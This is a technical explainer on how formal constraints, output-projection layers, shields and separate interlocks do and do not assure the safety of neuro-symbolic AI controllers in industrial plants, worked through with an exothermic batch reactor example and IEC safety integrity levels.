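# Reliability of neuro-symbolic AI in safety-critical industrial systems: what formal constraints can and cannot assure

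## What a neuro-symbolic industrial system is, and what counts as safe

Neuro-symbolic AI combines machine learning with explicit rules and logical reasoning. The learning part, usually a neural network, handles inputs for which nobody can write a good procedure, such as camera images or the noisy signals of a chemical plant. The symbolic part holds knowledge that people can write down, such as temperature limits and operating procedures. Industrial firms have reason to want both. Machine learning can make a plant run faster or waste less, but a neural network's outputs are not guaranteed to be safe, and in a refinery or on a railway one bad output can kill people. A rule that the network cannot break could provide a guarantee, but its value depends on where in the system the rule acts and what information it uses.

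Researchers use "neuro-symbolic" in a strict and a loose sense. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, use it strictly, for a single model that combines neural networks and formal logic. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, use it loosely. They argue that industry has built such systems for a decade without using the name, by writing ordinary code around each learned component to encode domain knowledge and keep the component under control. They consider assurance the hardest part of these industrial systems. The loose sense is more useful for safety, because we need to know what a limit guarantees whether it is a hand-written limit on a valve or an elaborate logic layer.

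### Learned models, rules and grounding

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers choose the model's structure, which has many adjustable numbers, and a loss, which measures the model's error on examples. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers until the loss is small. A symbolic rule, or constraint, is a formal statement that outputs, actions or states must satisfy. A system's specification is its full set of constraints.

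One example is an exothermic batch reactor, a vessel in which two chemicals react and give off heat. One chemical is in the vessel from the start and a pump feeds in the other over several hours, while a cooling jacket carries the heat away. The mixture must stay below 150 °C. Above that temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, the extra heat speeds up the reaction, and the pressure can burst the vessel. Faster feeding finishes the batch sooner, so running close to the limit is profitable. The plant uses two learned models. One estimates the mixture's temperature from several indirect signals, such as pressure and the flow through the jacket, because no single probe measures the hottest spot. The other proposes the feed rate. A simple constraint for this plant would be that the feed valve is shut if the mixture is hot, where "hot" means 135 °C or more.

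The word "hot" in that rule is a symbol, and something has to connect it to the actual mixture. Here the learned temperature estimator supplies that connection, which is called the symbol's grounding.

De Smet and De Raedt's definition makes the division of labour exact. Let φ be a rule and let ω be an interpretation, meaning one assignment of values to all the symbols. A logic function l(φ, ω) picks out the interpretations that satisfy the rule, and a belief function b(φ, ω), usually computed by a neural network, gives each interpretation a weight. Neuro-symbolic inference adds up the product of the two over all interpretations:

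F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

The general definition uses an integral instead of the sum, to allow for continuous quantities. The reactor rule has two yes-or-no symbols, "hot" and "open", so it has four interpretations, and only hot-and-open breaks the rule. Suppose the network gives "hot" a probability of 0.9 and "open" a probability of 0.2, and that the two are independent, for simplicity. The forbidden combination has weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so F is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

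Now suppose the mixture is at 155 °C with the valve wide open, but the network gives "hot" a probability of only 0.01. The weight of the forbidden combination is then 0.01 and F is 0.99, so the plant appears to satisfy the rule almost perfectly even though it may explode within minutes. F measures how well the rule agrees with the network's probabilities. The vessel's actual state affects F only through those probabilities, so correct logic downstream cannot fix a wrong one. Training on rules does not reliably prevent this either, since a model can satisfy every rule and answer correctly using symbols that have the wrong meaning. Researchers call this fault a reasoning shortcut.

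### Five places where a rule can act

The training loss is the weakest of them. Engineers add a penalty that grows as F falls, such as the negative logarithm of F, which is about 0.20 in the first calculation above. The training algorithm then balances this penalty against ordinary accuracy. The result is a soft constraint, which training encourages the network to satisfy but does not enforce. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of the French research agency CNRS, says clearly that such penalties do not by themselves guarantee compliance on future inputs. It also says that a network that gets some of its knowledge from rules may need less data. This possible benefit is a reason to use the penalty, but it does not show that the system is safe.

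Engineers can instead build the rule into the output layer, the last step of the network's computation. The layer gives zero probability to every forbidden output, or moves a forbidden number to the nearest permitted one. In the reactor, it would set the feed rate to zero whenever the incoming temperature estimate is 135 °C or more. This is a hard constraint, and bad training cannot undo it. But the layer relies on the estimate, so it would not stop the feed if the estimate were 120 °C and the mixture were actually at 155 °C.

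A shield is a component outside the network that can check each action before the plant carries it out, and block or replace an unsafe one. With a model of the plant, a shield can also check an action's later effects. A feed rate that is harmless now may leave enough unreacted material in the vessel to push it past the limit ten minutes later, and a check on the present output alone would miss that. Marra and colleagues add that a shield can work during training, where trial and error on a real plant would be dangerous. They also note that the guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment, and that reasoning over longer horizons can take much more computation.

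When there is more time, a checker can examine a whole proposal. For example, the learned model could write the feed schedule for an entire batch the evening before, and a separate program could compute the heat balance for every minute of the schedule and accept or reject it. Similarly, in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, a neural network proposes steps of a proof and the proof-checking language Lean verifies them. The model may be wrong quite often, since a rejected schedule wastes only some computing time. Unlike a proof, though, a schedule still has to be carried out after it is checked, and one that was correct when checked can become dangerous if the cooling jacket clogs overnight.

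The last design is the separate interlock, which process engineers used long before neural networks. A temperature probe with its own simple logic shuts the feed valve and turns the cooling to full, whatever the learned models output. IEC (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission's process-industry standard IEC 61511-1, requires a firm's ordinary control system to be independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the firm qualifies the control system to the standard as well. On the strict definition an interlock is hardly neuro-symbolic, but it is the only one of the five designs whose guarantee does not depend on a learned model. This is true only while engineers keep it separate. If they fed the interlock from the learned temperature estimator to save the cost of a probe, one wrong estimate could both cause overheating and stop the interlock from reacting to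 it. Under the standard, this is a common cause failure, and engineers must look for it.

Chiatti and colleagues arrange techniques on a similar scale of assurance, from networks that need external validation, through relaxed constraints and mixed handling of constraints, to systems that engineers verify after training and finally systems verified by design. A higher rank means that a requirement binds the network more firmly, but the requirement itself may still be wrong. They acknowledge this limit for networks with physical laws built into their architecture, whose assurances can degrade when the assumed physics is wrong or incomplete.

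### Hazards, safety functions and failures

IEC (2004), a basic guide to the general standard IEC 61508, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so things can still go wrong in a system that engineers call safe. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the motor protects against the same danger but is not part of functional safety.

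A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the reactor, the hazard is the hot reacting mixture, and the hazardous event is a temperature above 150 °C. A safe state is a condition in which the process is under control, here with the feed shut and the cooling on. The cooling stays on because feed already in the vessel keeps reacting after the valve closes. IEC 61511 notes that in such cases the safe state exists only while somebody or something continues to control the process. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event.

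The IEC guide shows how precise a safety function has to be. Its example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and the function must meet safety integrity level 2. The statement has a trigger, an action, a time limit and a required dependability. Written the same way, the reactor's safety function could read: "When the measured temperature reaches 135 °C, the feed valve shall close and the cooling shall go to full within 60 seconds, at safety integrity level 2."

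Safety integrity levels, or SILs, are the four grades of dependability in IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it. For a function that works continuously, the grade sets a target range for dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts only on demand, such as a shutdown needed less than once a year, engineers can instead use the probability that it fails when needed. The third column of the table converts the hourly rates into years of continuous operation.

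| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of operation per dangerous failure | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

IEC 61511 also limits the reliability a firm may claim for ordinary control equipment. When such equipment can create the need for a shutdown, engineers may not assume that its dangerous failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. A learned feed controller that runs as part of the ordinary control system is subject to this limit however well it performs. Any claim of greater safety has to be based on other layers of protection.

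The numbers in the table suit random hardware failures best. Nobody can predict when a particular valve spring will corrode or a relay will wear out, but the failure rates across thousands of them are stable enough to use in calculations. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a software mistake or a missing line in the specification, and recurs under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. According to IEC 61511, engineers cannot quantify such failures statistically. Standards therefore address them mainly by setting requirements for how people specify, build and check a system, with stricter requirements at higher levels. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page by a British industry body, gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third edition. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a catalogue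 entry for the draft, mentions a clearer distinction between the level a function requires and the systematic capability a design achieves.

### Why learned models fit badly

A trained network's errors are systematic in this sense because a fixed network and all its copies normally give the same wrong answer whenever they receive the same input. Adding an identical backup helps when a valve spring wears out, but not when a network makes a bad estimate.

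Accuracy on a test set does not translate into a SIL either. Suppose the temperature estimator produces one value a second, or 3,600 an hour. If every error were dangerous and errors occurred independently, even the least strict end of SIL 2 would allow only one error in 3.6 billion estimates. In practice, not all errors are dangerous, which could loosen the requirement, but errors cluster in unusual conditions, which could raise the risk. A test score does not show which effect is larger. Measuring the failure rate by running the plant would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a firm would need about three million hours without a failure, or some 340 years, under conditions that never change.

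The same arithmetic applies to ordinary safety software, but people can check that software's design step by step against a written specification. IEC 61511 lists what the specification must contain, including the safe state for each function, the measurements and their trip points, and the time within which the system must act. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that learned models do not fit this method because they have no such specification, only a choice of training data and a loss in its place. No sentence in any document corresponds to a particular piece of the model's behaviour, so nobody can trace that behaviour to a requirement. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing standards can cover it.

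Training a learned model on new data to deal with one risk can also change how it behaves towards the others, whereas in ordinary software engineers design the measures against different risks so that they do not interfere and can be tested separately. The usual test methods also rely on a rough match between the structure of a problem and the structure of the code that solves it, which most learned models lack.

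Conventional systems have such troubles too. According to the IEC guide, programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every way they can fail, and incorrect and incomplete specifications are among the causes of dangerous failure. But a conventional system has a specification, and people can find the mistake in it.

The main appeal of adding rules to a learned model is that engineers can check the system against them. For example, "If the mixture is hot, the feed valve is shut" is part of a written specification. But this rule covers only the decision to shut the valve. The plant needs a learned estimator to judge whether the mixture is hot because nobody can write down which pattern of pressures and flows counts as "hot".

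### The chain behind any guarantee

Suppose a vendor promises that formal rules will keep the reactor below 150 °C. The promise holds if the rule captures the hazard, its symbols match the world, the system enforces the rule, and the enforced action works in time. Marra and colleagues state the first two as conditions on any neuro-symbolic guarantee. The other two come from ordinary safety engineering. A dangerous failure can occur only if at least one of the four conditions fails. Let p₁ to p₄ be the probabilities that the respective conditions fail during a batch. The probability of a dangerous failure is then at most p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄, whether or not the conditions fail independently. A mathematical proof that a shield blocks every forbidden action affects only p₃, the probability that enforcement fails.

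The first term is the hardest to quantify because a missing rule is a systematic fault. Suppose the stirrer stops. The feed collects in the vessel without reacting and the temperature stays low, so the rule about hot mixtures allows the valve to stay open. The system is obeying its rule, but the rule doesn't limit how much unreacted feed can build up. When an operator restarts the stirrer, hours of accumulated feed react at once.

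Symbols can lose their meaning even when the software does not change. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which gives the model inputs unlike its training data. A separate interlock does not rely on the learned estimator, but its probe can also give a misleading reading, for example if it is near the cold wall of the vessel while the centre overheats.

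If a rule acts only in the training loss, nothing enforces it during operation. Enforcement of hard constraints can also fail, either through a programming error in the shield or because somebody has switched the shield off for maintenance. Process plants need such overrides, and IEC 61511 requires the specification to cover them and to state how staff will clear them afterwards.

The last link depends on how the equipment and the mixture behave. Suppose the probe can read 2 °C too low, the mixture warms by 3 °C in the minute that the valve takes to close, and the unreacted feed then adds another 10 °C. To keep the mixture within 150 °C, the interlock has to act at 150 − 2 − 3 − 10 = 135 °C, the figure in the rule. If engineers set it at 145 °C to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, the mixture could still reach 160 °C even with a correct rule, symbols accurate within their tolerance and perfect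 enforcement.

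## Proofs about a single output

The simplest property to prove about a learned model is that every output obeys a rule, whatever the input. Such a proof considers each output separately, so it does not cover the combined effect of a sequence of actions. It also does not check whether the inputs are correct. A suitable output layer can guarantee that every output obeys the rule, but including the rule only in the training loss cannot.

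### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned logical rules into a training penalty. Suppose a network gives a probability pᵢ to each of n yes-or-no symbols, and α is a rule about those symbols. Up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is

L(α, p) = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the interpretations that satisfy α. In each one, the first product covers the true symbols and the second covers the false ones. If the symbols are independent, each bracket is the probability of one interpretation. The whole sum is the quantity F from the reactor example, and the semantic loss is its negative logarithm. Xu and colleagues proved that only the semantic loss and its multiples meet a short list of natural requirements. As a result, two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule always produce the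 same loss, whereas with penalties based on fuzzy logic they can produce different losses.

Engineers multiply the semantic loss by a weight w before adding it to the ordinary loss. A larger w penalizes violations more heavily but does not forbid them. Even a semantic loss of zero on every training example would not prove that the network satisfies the constraint on a new input, because the loss covers only the training examples, and networks that agree on all of them can still differ on every other input. To rule out violations on new inputs, engineers would need a bound on how much the network's output can change between examples, which the semantic loss does not provide.

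The loss can also be low when the output violates the constraint. Suppose the network gives "hot" and "open" a probability of 0.51 each. Then F is 1 − 0.51² = 0.74 and the loss is only 0.30. But if the plant uses the more probable value of each symbol, it gets a hot mixture with an open valve, the one forbidden combination. In Xu and colleagues' test on finding routes through a small grid, about 30% of the trained network's outputs on new examples were not valid routes.

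Penalties can still reduce the need for labelled data, because they require only the rule, not the correct answer. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) lists better performance as another reason to give a network background knowledge.

### Projection and the two-flow example

The most common way for an output layer to enforce a rule on numbers is projection, which moves the network's raw output y to the nearest permitted point. For one linear rule, a·y ≤ b, the formula is

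P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

The term a·y − b is the amount by which the output exceeds the limit. If the output is within the limit, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves the output perpendicular to the boundary, just far enough to reach it. Taking the dot product of both sides with a shows that the moved output lies on the boundary: a·P(y) = a·y − (a·y − b) = b. This proof uses no facts about the network, so the guarantee holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. For an equality constraint, the formula is the same without the "max".

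Suppose a pump delivers 10 litres a minute into two pipes, and a learned model estimates the flow in each. The two flows must sum to 10, so a = (1, 1) and ‖a‖² = 2. The model estimates (7, 5), which is 2 too much in total, so the layer subtracts 2/2 = 1 from each flow, giving (6, 4). The true flows are (9, 1).

| | First flow | Second flow | Sum | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
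| Model's estimate | 7 | 5 | 12 | √(2² + 4²) = 4.47 |
| After projection | 6 | 4 | 10 | √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 |

The total error has fallen, and it was bound to. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let C be a convex set of permitted outputs that contains the truth t, and let p be the point of C nearest to y. The angle at p between the directions to y and to t cannot be acute. If it were, a short step from p towards t would stay inside C and come closer to y, so p would not be the nearest point after all. In symbols, (y − p)·(t − p) ≤ 0. Therefore

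‖y − t‖² = ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − t‖² − 2(y − p)·(t − p) ≥ ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − t‖²

and the distance from p to t cannot exceed the distance from y to t. In the example the squares are 20 = 2 + 18.

However, the error on the first flow has grown from 2 to 3. The theorem limits only the sum of the squared errors, which can fall while one error rises. The rule fixes the total flow but contains no information about which estimate is wrong, so the layer subtracts the same amount from both. The right correction would have raised the first flow by 2 and lowered the second by 4. Suppose the first pipe carries the reactive feed into the reactor and an alarm sounds when the estimate exceeds 6.5. The raw estimate of 7 would have set off the alarm, but the corrected estimate of 6 does not, so the correction has made the output more dangerous even though it now obeys a true physical law and is closer to the truth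 overall.

Engineers who trust the first estimate more can weight the distance so that the second flow takes most of the correction. In this example, the first flow would still end up no higher than 7, because both corrections would be downwards. A separate limit on each flow works better. If the rules require the first flow to be between 8 and 10 and the second between 0 and 2, projection moves each estimate to the nearest end of its range. Neither error can then grow, as long as the true flows are within their ranges.

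The theorem also requires the true flows to satisfy the rule. If the pipes leak and the true flows are (7, 1), projection changes a good estimate, (7, 2), to (7.5, 2.5), which is less accurate for both flows.

### Several linear rules at once

With several inequalities, there is generally no formula for the nearest permitted point, and a solver has to search for it on every input. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, avoid the search by giving up the requirement that the point be the nearest. Their layer handles rules of the form b₁ ≤ Ay ≤ b₂, where each row of the matrix A is one rule with a lower and an upper limit. The matrix and the limits may depend on the input, so the largest permitted feed rate could fall as the estimated temperature rises. The layer computes

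P(y) = y + A⁺ [ max(0, b₁ − Ay) − max(0, Ay − b₂) ], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The square bracket contains the shortfall or excess for each rule. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the formula by A shows that the layer changes each rule's value by exactly that amount. The layer therefore raises any value below its lower limit to that limit, lowers any value above its upper limit to that limit, and leaves all other values unchanged.

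The proof requires that, for every input, at least one output satisfies all the rules. It also requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, so A can't have more rows than there are output variables. A controller that sets only a feed rate and a cooling rate can therefore have at most two such two-sided rules.

HardNet does not generally choose the nearest point, so the theorem about total distance does not apply to it. Suppose the first flow may be at most 6 and the total at most 10. If the estimate is (7, 3) and the truth is (6, 2), HardNet lowers the first flow to 6 but keeps the total at 10, which was already within its limit, so the result is (6, 4). The distance from the truth grows from 1.41 to 2. Projection would have given (6, 3), at a distance of 1.

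Hard constraints might prevent a network from learning anything useful. For example, a controller that always outputs a feed rate of zero never overfeeds the reactor, but it makes no product. Universal approximation theorems show that ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to within any tolerance. Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate a class of functions, networks with their layer can approximate every function in that class that obeys the rules, provided that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region and A varies continuously with them. The layer leaves the target function unchanged, because the target already obeys the rules, and it can increase the network's distance from the target only by a bounded factor, so a sufficiently accurate raw network remains accurate after the correction.

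This theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them or how much data that would take, so it gives no information about the accuracy of a particular trained network.

The layer runs quickly. On optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, Min and Azizan's network processed the test set in 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for a conventional solver.

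In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove the condition on the rows of A. They show that HardNet's output can fall outside the permitted region when rules are linearly dependent. For each group of rules no larger than the number of outputs, their layer calculates a candidate output that meets the group's limits exactly. It then discards candidates that break any other rule and keeps the remaining one nearest to the raw output. If the permitted region is not empty, at least one candidate survives, because some group of this size defines a corner, edge or face that lies wholly within the region.

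The method can be slow because the number of groups it checks can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m rules. With 20 rules and 5 outputs, there are 21,699. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, with five outputs, their layer took about 1.3 seconds on the test set and broke no rules, while HardNet took 1.8 milliseconds and broke some. A version that checks fewer groups took about 45% less time. The output can also jump when two candidates are equally near, which could be a problem if it controls a valve.

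*A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2023) describes a layer that starts from a point known to be inside the permitted region. The network outputs a direction and a number between 0 and 1. The layer calculates the distance to the boundary in that direction, then multiplies it by the number to decide how far to move. If the region is convex, the whole path lies inside it. For n outputs and m constraints, the computation grows in proportion to nm for linear constraints and n²m for quadratic ones. Min and Azizan point out that the method may need a new interior point for each input if the constraints change.

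### Layers that work in steps

Many physical limits are nonlinear. For example, the heat that a cooling jacket removes depends on the coolant flow multiplied by its rise in temperature. Layers that enforce such limits often compute their output iteratively, as does *Pinet* (2025), an orthogonal projection layer that can follow any network. A plant cannot wait indefinitely for the iterations to converge, so the important property is the one that holds when the layer stops.

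*HardNet++* (2026) covers nonlinear equalities and inequalities. It proves that enough steps make the violation as small as the engineers want, but not that the violation reaches zero. Engineers can allow for the remaining violation by adding a margin to an upper limit, but not to an equality. For example, if the violation is known to be below 0.1 °C, they can set the layer's limit at 149.9 °C instead of 150 °C.

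*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of rules, those whose permitted region is an ellipsoid. If the step sizes and one other setting stay within stated bounds, the output is inside the region after any number of steps, and further steps can bring it closer to the exact projection. This suits a controller with a deadline, because stopping early leaves the output less accurate but still within the rule.

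Such layers can make training harder. If the feed rate is limited to 10, raw outputs of 12 and 15 both become 10, so training gets no signal about which was worse or how to improve. The polynomial layer has a similar problem where its output barely responds to the network's proposal. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes one of a family of layers that guarantee a permitted output without a large iterative solver. The paper acknowledges that, for existing layers, it is less clear how close training comes to the best solution, particularly when the layer changes the raw output a lot.

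### Logical rules and the cost of counting

Other rules concern labels, such as "if the pump is blocked, it is faulty". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, enforce such a rule with a layer that takes the maximum of the two labels' scores. If the network gives "blocked" a score of 0.7 and "faulty" 0.4, the layer raises "faulty" to 0.7. Applying the same threshold to both scores then cannot label the pump blocked but not faulty. The labels satisfy the rule, but both may be wrong if the pump is not blocked.

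The method also works for rules with several conditions and with "not". Its running time grows linearly with the number of rules, provided that no label depends on itself through a loop of rules that includes a "not". The pair "if valve 1 is not open, valve 2 is open" and "if valve 2 is not open, valve 1 is open" breaks this condition. If the network predicts that neither valve is open, adding either one would satisfy both rules, so there is no single smallest correction. Rule sets that break the condition may have several smallest corrections or none, and finding one can take exponential time.

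Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, allow any rule in propositional logic, the logic of yes-or-no symbols joined by "and", "or" and "not". Let q(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to a complete set of labels y for the input x, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the rule permits those labels and 0 if it does not. The layer outputs

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ q(y | x) · c(x, y)

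Every forbidden set of labels gets a probability of exactly zero, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The division is possible only if the network gives nonzero weight to at least one permitted set. If the labels are independent, Z is again the quantity F.

In the reactor example, the layer can satisfy the rule by changing the label for a measured temperature and leaving the valve open. Suppose the network gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 and "open" 0.9. The forbidden combination has weight 0.54, and removing it leaves Z = 0.46. The most probable remaining combination is a cool mixture with an open valve, at 0.36/0.46 = 0.78, and the probability of "hot" drops from 0.6 to 0.13. Engineers can prevent this by making "hot" a fixed input to the rule, which Ahmed and colleagues' formulation allows. When that input is true, the layer can satisfy the rule only by shutting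 the valve.

Calculating Z takes the most computation. With n symbols there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Marra and colleagues note that calculating Z exactly, a task called weighted model counting, is #P-hard. The class #P covers problems of counting solutions, while the better-known class NP covers problems of deciding whether a solution exists. If every probability is one half, each combination has weight 1/2ⁿ, so Z · 2ⁿ is the number of combinations that satisfy the rule. A method that calculated Z quickly for every rule could therefore quickly count the solutions of any logical formula, and no such method is known.

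Software first compiles the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the circuits for the rule and for the network's probabilities have compatible structures, the layer's running time is at most proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes. The computation can still be slow because the rule's circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the rule. In their test on routes across a 12-by-12 map, the compiled rule had a size of 10¹⁰.

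Marra and colleagues point to algorithms for cases where exact counting takes too long. These algorithms produce certified lower and upper bounds and narrow the gap between them until time runs out. A bound may be enough for a safety check. If F is certified to be at least 0.999, the forbidden combinations have a total probability of at most 0.001, according to the network's own estimates.

### Rules with "or"

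Some rules split the permitted region into pieces. For example, a pump may have to run either below 3 litres a minute or above 7, because it vibrates dangerously in between. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) describes a layer for linear rules of this kind, which works as long as the rules do not contradict one another. Pal and Li (2026) note in *DisjunctiveNet* that this layer corrects the variables one at a time in a fixed order, while their own corrects them all together.

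Pal and Li's layer takes the rules that apply to the current input and lists every way of choosing one alternative from each. It then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and a linear objective, over the smallest convex region that contains all these combinations, with the distance from the raw output as an extra variable. Pal and Li prove that an optimal corner of the enlarged region always satisfies the original rules. For example, if the permitted values are 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, a raw output of 4.5 becomes 3.

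The guarantee depends on the solver returning a corner solution, as the simplex method does. A raw output of 5 is equally far from 3 and 7, so every mixture of the two is an equally good solution to the linear program, including the forbidden value 5. The correction can also increase the total error, because the permitted region is not convex. If the true value is 7, moving the estimate from 4.5 to 3 raises the error from 2.5 to 4.

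Ten active rules with three alternatives each produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, though many are impossible in practice. A simpler version treats each rule separately, so its size grows linearly with the number of rules, but it loses the guarantee. On a simulated cooling-control task with seven rules, the exact layer took 28.6 milliseconds per input, while the network alone took less than a microsecond.

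If the active rules contradict one another, no output can satisfy them all. When this happened in Pal and Li's experiment on classifying blood cells, they let the network's raw output through unchanged. In a reactor, doing so would remove the protection just when the specification had failed. A plant would need a different default, such as shutting off the feed and keeping the cooling on, and its engineers would have to show separately that this default is safe.

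## Proofs about behaviour over time

An output layer can keep every feed rate within its limit while the reactor still overheats, because heat and unreacted material build up from one permitted feed to the next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the rule against hitting the wall, but no braking can stop it in time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) warns against checking only whether a machine's next state is permitted, because by the time the check fails, it may be too late to act. A proof about behaviour over time therefore has to identify the states from which some action can still keep the plant safe.

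### Invariant sets

A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a plant that starts in the set never leaves it. Invariance alone does not make a set safe, because the set of all possible states, including dangerous ones, is also forward invariant. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore uses the term "safe set" only for an invariant set that lies entirely within the region the constraints permit.

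A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, the available actions can keep the plant in the set. The largest such set within the permitted region is the viability kernel. If the plant starts outside the kernel, no controller can prevent an eventual violation.

Hobbs and colleagues calculate the kernel for a vehicle that is approaching an obstacle and can slow down by at most one unit of speed per unit of time. At speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it is in the kernel if v² ≤ 2d, where d is the remaining distance. At a distance of 8, the highest safe speed is 4. A vehicle at speed 5 would need 12.5 to stop, so it will hit the obstacle even though it has not yet broken any rule.

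### The reactor calculation

A simple version of the reactor needs only one equation. In each step, the mixture's temperature T changes as follows:

next T = T + u − 4

Here u is the feed, measured as the degrees of heating it causes in one step, and the cooling jacket removes 4 °C per step. With the feed shut, the mixture cools, so the set of temperatures up to 150 °C is control invariant. A shield can keep the plant in this set by capping the feed at 154 − T.

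At 147 °C, the learned controller proposes a feed of 9, which would heat the mixture to 152 °C. The shield cuts the feed to 7, and the mixture reaches 150 °C instead. Whenever the temperature is at or below 150 °C at one step, the shield keeps it there at the next, so by induction a batch that starts within the limit stays within it. The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses a feed, so it holds for any feed the controller proposes, including a mistaken one.

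It does use the temperature, however. If the sensor reads 145 °C when the mixture is at 147 °C, the shield calculates 145 + 9 − 4 = 150 and permits the full feed of 9. The plant reaches 152 °C although the shield's logic is correct. Engineers can prevent this by lowering the limit in the shield's calculation by 2 °C.

| Case | True temperature | Reading | Limit in the shield | Feed permitted | Next true temperature |
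|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate sensor | 147 °C | 147 °C | 150 °C | 7 | 150 °C |
| Sensor reads low | 147 °C | 145 °C | 150 °C | 9 | 152 °C |
| Sensor reads low, with margin | 147 °C | 145 °C | 148 °C | 7 | 150 °C |

The margin works only if the sensor never reads more than 2 °C too low. For a temperature probe, engineers can establish this bound through calibration and regular checks. If the reading comes from a learned estimator, they need a separate argument that the bound holds, including for inputs unlike the training data.

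In a variant of the plant, unreacted material heats the mixture by another 6 °C after the feed is shut. The set of temperatures up to 150 °C is then no longer invariant, because a shutdown at 147 °C leads to a peak of 153 °C. The shutdown must start by 144 °C, or by a reading of 142 °C if the sensor can read 2 °C low. A mixture between 144 °C and 150 °C is still within the limit but will exceed it even if the feed is shut immediately, like the car in front of the wall.

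If the amount of unreacted material varies, the shield needs a second variable q, the temperature rise still to come, and the condition becomes T + q ≤ 150. An engineer who leaves q out of the model can still produce a mathematically correct proof that the shield keeps the temperature below 150 °C, but the proof would apply to a plant without unreacted material.

### Shields computed from temporal logic

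For larger specifications, software can compute the invariant set. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a specification in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. One of their examples is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres that must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, its inlet valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, half of the valve rule is

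G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

where G means "at every step" and each X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. The method covers safety specifications, meaning those for which any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. A rule that the valve must open eventually is not of this kind, because at any given moment it could still open later.

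Engineers also have to describe what the plant might do. In the tank, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 while the valve is open. This description, called an abstraction, can be rough, but it has to include every behaviour of the real plant.

The software combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between two players. At each turn, the player representing the plant chooses any behaviour that the abstraction allows, and the player representing the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the specification is broken. The software removes every state from which the plant can force a loss at the next turn. It then repeatedly removes every state from which the plant can force the game into a removed state, until no such states remain. The states that are left form the winning region, which is an invariant set. The shield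 permits exactly the actions that keep the game in this region whatever the plant does next.

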